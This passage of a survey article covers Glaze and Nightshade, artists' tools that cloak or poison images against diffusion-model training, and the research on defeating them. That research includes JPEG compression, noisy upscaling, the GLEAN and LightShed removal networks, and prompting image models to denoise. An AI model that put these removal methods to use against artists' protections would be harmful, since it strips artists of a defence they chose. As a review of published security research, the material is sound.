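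The user study fits this only loosely. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 56% on quality for Alphonse Mucha, whose posters have clear outlines and flat colour, and 26% for Albrecht Dürer, whose prints are full of fine lines. But against Anti-DreamBooth, it scored 42% for Dürer, so loss of detail cannot be the whole explanation. Each figure comes from only 50 votes. Across all ten artists, the quality score was just two points below the style score, which does not suggest that the attack generally ruins the pictures.

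The team released version 2.1 in June 2024, the same day it published the reply, and planned to add it to WebGlaze later that week. It described the changes as "short term tweaks" that made the 2.0 algorithm more resistant to noisy upscaling, and said it was planning a stronger long-term update. The announcement in the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* also mentions bug fixes. As with 2.0, the team did not explain how it had changed the algorithm. It showed results for three kinds of image (detailed photographs, highly textured art and smoother art). It wrote that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but that the effect of the attack still varies "quite a bit" between styles and artists.

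Hönig and colleagues, who are critics of Glaze, state in their introduction that version 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but they report no test of it. Their claim is stronger than that of the Glaze team, which claimed only additional robustness.

*Evaluating Glaze’s Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025), an independent study from Furtwangen University in Germany, tested whether Glaze 2.1 survives the routine processing that social media sites apply to uploads. It did not test noisy upscaling. The researchers applied Glaze at its strongest settings to 20 pictures by each of four artists (Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha) and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Then 90 people, recruited without regard to artistic knowledge, picked the generated images that best represented each artist's style.

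They selected 57.4% of the images from models trained on clean art and 26.5% of those from models trained on glazed art, so the cloak cut the rate by more than half. When the researchers saved the glazed pictures as JPEGs at 80% quality, roughly what they had measured on Instagram, the rate rose to 45.5%. This ordinary compression undid about 60% of the cloak's effect, even though no mimic was trying to remove it. Shrinking the pictures raised the rate to 42.8%, and blurring then sharpening them raised it to 38.2%. The Glaze Project tells users that compressing or resizing an image does not break Glaze.

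The choice of artists may make Glaze look less effective than it is for its intended users. All four are historical, so the team's objection to the IMPRESS tests applies here too. The most striking result was for Van Gogh, where participants chose 68.5% of the images from compressed glazed art and 54.4% of those from clean art. Nasyrov and colleagues justified using historical artists by citing Hönig and colleagues, who found that historical and contemporary artists fare alike. That finding came from pooled figures and is less certain for Glaze alone. Nasyrov and colleagues also generated up to 25 images per prompt when a model's output was uneven and showed participants the best three. A patient mimic might do the same, but 26.5% is therefore not the rate for a typical picture from glazed art.

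### The dispute over imperfect protection

Hönig and colleagues believe that no update can fix the underlying problem, because the artist always has to act first. The cloak on a downloaded picture never changes, so a mimic can wait for a better attack or test several. Version 2.1 doesn't protect a picture that a mimic saved with a 1.1.1 cloak. The artist can replace the public copy, but an internet archive may still hold the old one. The researchers add that their best methods use techniques older than Glaze, so mimics may have been bypassing it since the first release.

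Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust Glaze may publish work they would otherwise have kept back, so a weak cloak leaves them worse off than having no tool. Protection varied widely between artists in the study, and artists cannot check how vulnerable their own style is. The cloak also visibly damages their pictures. The researchers urge the development of other protections, preferably non-technical ones.

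The team replied that security is "an ongoing battle" and that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful without being future-proof. Mimicry harms artists every day, so even a tool that somebody later breaks can prevent much harm in the meantime. The team said that most artists understand this and will cloak their images again as needed, and that the researchers underestimate artists' resilience. It had warned from the start that Glaze was not a permanent solution. It summed up its critics' message as a call not to develop or release imperfect tools, but Hönig and colleagues did not go that far. They wrote that they wanted to help artists decide how to protect their work.

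The comparison with virus scanners holds only for new art. An updated scanner protects every file on a computer, including old ones, but an updated Glaze cannot protect copies that mimics have already taken. Protecting new art is still useful, since mimics often want an artist's current style. In the 2023 survey, over 40% of artists with work online expected to increase their number of online pieces by at least 25% within a year, and more than 81% said their style had changed over their career. But later attacks can target each new cloak too, and the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) announced further weaknesses a year after version 2.1.

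How much a weak cloak harms artists depends largely on what they would do without Glaze. If they would post the same pictures anyway, the cloak uses some computing time and slightly lowers image quality, but it may still stop a mimic who trains on the files as they are. A broken cloak is worse for artists who had taken their work down and reposted it because of Glaze, since it exposes them to a risk they had chosen to avoid. Neither side measured how many artists are in each group.

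## The plan to combine Glaze with Nightshade, and Glaze after version 2.1

### What Nightshade is for

Glaze protects an artist from a mimic who fine-tunes a model on that artist's pictures. It does little against companies that train base models, because they collect millions of pictures and one artist's cloaks barely affect what the model learns. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the SAND Lab's second tool, says that Glaze and Mist are not enough to discourage unauthorised scraping. It proposes Nightshade as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' opt-out requests.

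The user gives Nightshade a one-word tag for the main subject of a picture, such as "car". The program generates a picture of something unrelated and searches for a small change that moves the original's features towards it. In the University of Chicago user guide's example, people still see a car, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns that a car has four legs and a tail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the developers' estimate that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a model. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that the number can be so small because, for many subjects, training sets contain relatively few pictures. It adds that the damage spreads to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affects "wolf" and "puppy".

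A company could try to filter these pictures out. *Nightshade* argues that this would still help artists, because the company would then not train on their pictures. But in its guide, the University of Chicago advises against labelling pictures as "Nightshaded", since trainers would then filter them out and the poison would fail. Filtering should satisfy an artist who only wants to keep a picture out of the training data, but the wider deterrent depends on companies training on some of the pictures.

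Nightshade targets what a model learns about objects, so a mimic may still be able to copy the style of a shaded picture. The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) recommends that artists whose style might attract mimics not post pictures that are only shaded. Glaze alone does nothing to deter scraping, so an artist worried about both mimicry and scraping needs both changes in the same file.

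### The combined tool

When the team first presented Nightshade in October 2023, it planned to build the tool into Glaze as an optional feature. Nightshade 1.0 instead came out in January 2024 as a separate program with no Glaze protection. On 19 January the team wrote on Twitter that it would work on an integrated version, which would fix the extra artefacts that appear when an artist uses both programs. It also planned to add Nightshade to WebGlaze, which it called "just a matter of time". The Japanese article *画像に「毒」を盛ることでAIによる画像学習を防止するツール「Nightshade」が一般公開され誰でも使用可能に* (2024) reproduced these posts.

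The Glaze Project was more cautious on its download page, where it wrote that it was still testing how the two programs interact on one image and that the combined tool would be "released when ready". In November 2026, almost three years later, the project's website still listed Glaze and Nightshade as separate tools. The last Nightshade update on the download page is version 1.0.2, from 2 April 2024, which fixed an error on Macs with Apple chips.

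The team has not published a design for the combined tool, but the difficulty probably comes from the two methods' different targets. Glaze moves an image towards the same scene in another style, while Nightshade moves it towards a different subject. A single search could aim for both, for instance by moving a picture of a car towards a cow painted in the target style. That target is further away than either of the separate ones, so under the same limit on visible change the artist would probably get less of each effect. Loosening the limit could strengthen the effects but would make the cloak more visible.

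### Nightshade first, then Glaze

Until there is a combined tool, artists have to run the two programs one after the other. According to the University of Chicago's guide, they should resize and watermark the picture first, then run Nightshade, then Glaze, keeping the file in PNG format and converting it to JPEG only at the end. That conversion may remove some protection, since JPEG compression weakened the cloak considerably in the test by Nasyrov and colleagues.

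The guide warns that the programs "step on each other's toes a bit", and the download page warns of more visible artefacts. Glaze's formula helps to explain the artefacts. Glaze limits how much its output differs from its input, which in this case already contains Nightshade's changes. The combined changes can therefore exceed both programs' limits even when each program stays within its own.

The team does not explain the order. Glaze probably goes last because a later change can disturb an earlier one, and damage to the Glaze cloak harms the artist more. A weaker cloak makes that artist's style easier to copy, whereas other artists' pictures can make up for weaker Nightshade poison in one picture.

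The intensity setting works the same way in both programs, but this difference also affects how artists should set it. The guide says that Nightshade users can go below the default to keep a picture clean, because Nightshade is a poison. A weakly shaded picture still adds a little to the damage, whereas a weakly glazed one may leave its artist exposed. An artist who uses both and dislikes the result should therefore lower Nightshade's intensity first.

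### Programs that learn to remove the cloak

Noisy upscaling destroys fine detail regardless of how Glaze works. Another attack trains a network on pictures before and after cloaking to learn what the cloak looks like and subtract it.

Three months after the release of Glaze 2.1, Kim and Woo (2024) built GLEAN, an early tool for predicting the cloak from a glazed picture. They generated 120,000 artworks with Stable Diffusion and ran them through several versions of Glaze, including 2.1, at various strengths. They then trained a small network on 100,000 of the resulting pairs of original and glazed pictures. They chose a network design suited to repeating patterns because they had noticed that cloaks often show up as regular ripples in areas of flat colour.

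To test it, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on original, glazed and cleaned paintings by historical artists and asked 20 volunteers which imitations they preferred.

| Artist | Original art | Glazed art | Glazed art after GLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doré | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Rembrandt | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Van Gogh | 51% | 9% | 40% |

The cleaned art was almost as useful to the mimic as the originals. The test is small, though, and all three artists are famous enough for the base model to have learned their styles already. Kim and Woo do not specify which version of Glaze cloaked the test paintings. They noticed that the network sometimes removed real details, such as wrinkles or paint texture, as if they were part of the cloak. They contacted the Glaze team several times, received no answer, and decided to hold back their code until they got one.

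LightShed, which revealed the weaknesses that the University of Cambridge announced in 2025, applies the same idea to several protection tools. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August. They trained a network on examples they had made with the publicly available tools. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the first half of the network suppresses the picture's content and the second half reconstructs the cloak. LightShed then computes the reconstruction's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. A clean picture should give an almost blank reconstruction with very low entropy. If the entropy is above about 0.07, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstructed cloak from it.

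Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and didn't flag any clean ones. They say in their abstract that it also works against Glaze, but they don't give a figure for Glaze or name the version they tested, either there or on the LightShed website. They can't have tested version 2.2, because they deposited the trained model, listed as *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), in January 2025, before that version was released. They share the code only on request and only for research.

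A reliable detector would help a mimic even if it could not remove Glaze's cloaks, because the mimic could then purify only the cloaked pictures. This would answer one of the team's objections to IMPRESS. The Nightshade figure shows that such a detector is possible for a closely related tool, though Glaze's changes may be harder to recognise.

In July 2026, almost a year after the conference, the Glaze Project had still not added LightShed to the list of known attacks on its main information page. The project also still described Glaze's changes as hard to locate or reverse-engineer because they differ on every picture. GLEAN and LightShed are designed to handle that variation by predicting a separate cloak for each picture. Keeping the source code closed doesn't prevent this kind of attack either, because anyone who can run Glaze can produce as many training pairs as their computing time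 allows.

### A measurement of the two cloaks together

Martin and colleagues, three researchers at the University of California, Davis, used LightShed to study what happens when an artist follows the Glaze team's advice and uses both tools. They took nine pictures in different styles and used the default settings to make three protected copies of each, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze.

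Inside LightShed's network, copies with both cloaks resembled copies with Glaze alone, while copies with only Nightshade formed a separate group. The researchers concluded that the tool applied last dominates, which would support the advice to run Glaze last. Another test, in which they covered parts of a clean picture one at a time to see how closely each cloak follows the picture's shapes, was less clear. On three 3D models, the double cloak looked more like Nightshade's, even though Glaze was applied last. The researchers took this as further evidence that the tool applied last dominates.

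Frequency analysis separates broad patterns in a picture from fine ones. In the examples that Martin and colleagues show, the double cloak added more energy overall than either cloak alone, which fits the Glaze team's warning about artefacts.

The researchers report that LightShed's detection rates were 50.0% for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for the two combined. They present these as rates for pictures protected with the tools, but no whole number out of nine gives 93.8%. The figure does match 45 out of 48, and a separate experiment in the study used 48 test pictures for each type of cloak. In that experiment, the researchers laid the patterns over a single clean picture through masks that let only part of each pattern through. The rates probably come from there, in which case the 50% is weak evidence of how often LightShed would detect a complete Glaze cloak. The comparison still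 suggests that adding the second tool makes a picture easier to recognise as protected.

The study does not measure protection, because nobody fine-tuned a generator on the pictures. It is still unknown whether Glaze works as well on a picture already treated with Nightshade as on an untreated one, or how much of Nightshade's poisoning effect remains after Glaze is applied.

### Version 2.2

The Glaze Project announced version 2.2 in a single line on its website, as a Windows release that supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. The line is undated, but archived copies of the site suggest it appeared between May and September 2026. Nvidia launched the cards in January 2025. Glaze runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that needs a new build for each new generation of cards, so older versions of Glaze probably could not use the 50-series.

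The 2.2 announcement does not mention any change to the cloak. On the same page, the team describes 2.1 as including "changes to resist a new attack", so it would presumably have mentioned stronger protection in 2.2 too. In June 2024 the team promised a more substantial defence against attacks like noisy upscaling, but it has not presented 2.2 as that update. It has therefore published no reason for artists to redo work they already cloaked with 2.1.

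The announcement does not mention a Mac version either. Mac users with Apple chips probably still have 2.1, and Intel Macs were still on 1.1.1 when version 2.0 came out. The Glaze Project now directs all Mac users to WebGlaze, along with people with an older PC or a graphics card from another maker.

### Models after SDXL

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two families of open models from 2024, differ from SDXL in design and have new encoders. A cloak computed for an older model has to transfer to them to be effective, as version 1 cloaks had to transfer to SDXL. There appears to be no published test of Glaze 2.1 or 2.2 against mimicry with either family or any newer model.

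Most outside tests of Glaze have used much older base models. *BridgePure* (2024), a study of another removal method, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 20 paintings by Stas Voloshin, the cartoon artist from the small test of version 2.0. *StyleProtect* (2025), which proposes a rival tool, compared that tool with the Glaze program on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Nasyrov and colleagues also used to test Glaze 2.1.

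Researchers have tested other protections on the newer models, but these results are hard to apply to Glaze. *BlurGuard* (2025) includes tests of Mist on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The researchers computed the protection on the same models they tested, so the results do not show whether it transfers to other models. The models also edited single pictures without fine-tuning on an artist's work.

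The newer models may also be able to remove Glaze's protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". They used four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This removed the protection in all eight of their case studies, and the larger, more capable models generally did it better. They also tried to build two protections that would withstand the method, but both failed.

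In their user study of style mimicry, which covered Mist, the simple prompts beat LightShed. Glaze might do somewhat better or worse, but the method is similar in principle to noisy upscaling, which left Glaze and Mist with similar protection when Hönig and colleagues tested it. A mimic could clean the pictures with FLUX and then fine-tune an older model on them, so even a cloak that transfers well to new base models would not solve this problem.

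Newer base models can also imitate more styles without fine-tuning. The Glaze Project warns that Glaze does little for styles already trained into base models such as SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, including popular types of anime such as the style of the game *Genshin Impact*. In March 2025, according to the LightShed website, ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. They did not have to fine-tune anything, so cloaking the studio's new pictures would hardly have stopped them. Glaze is most useful to artists whose work barely appears in the base model's training data, and there may be fewer of them with each new model.

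The closed source code makes it harder to fill these gaps. *CopyrightMeter* (2024), a comparison of protection tools, used Cao and colleagues' rebuild of Glaze because the code for 2.1 was not available. In a check against the real program at its highest settings, the rebuild protected pictures slightly less and changed them less. Kim and Woo could not run the program on a computing cluster, and they estimated that glazing a large collection of paintings on one good graphics card would take four to seven months.

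More recent studies leave Glaze out. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compares its method with nine others, none of them Glaze. The researchers ran eight of the nine from the developers' code, adjusting the strength and the target model to make the comparison fair. Glaze does not allow these adjustments. Their own method protects a picture in about one second on a 50-series graphics card. The study dates from November 2026 but tests no model newer than SDXL.

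Another study from the same month, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), addresses a problem Glaze users have had since the team dropped the CLIP check. It tested six protection methods, again not including Glaze, on 300 artworks. At the same strength, some works were well protected and others hardly at all, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. When every work got the same method and strength, 17.8% fell short of a basic level of protection, the level at which human raters judged about half of the imitations to be failures. Among the quarter of works that were hardest to protect, 48.4% fell short.

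The researchers then built a program that runs a short trial on each picture, predicts how well the picture will be protected, and recommends the weakest setting likely to be enough. At the same average visibility, the share of works that were not protected enough dropped to 3.8%. The program also warns the artist when no setting is likely to work. It needs data recorded while the cloak is being computed, which outsiders cannot get from Glaze, so the Glaze team would probably have to build an equivalent for Glaze users.
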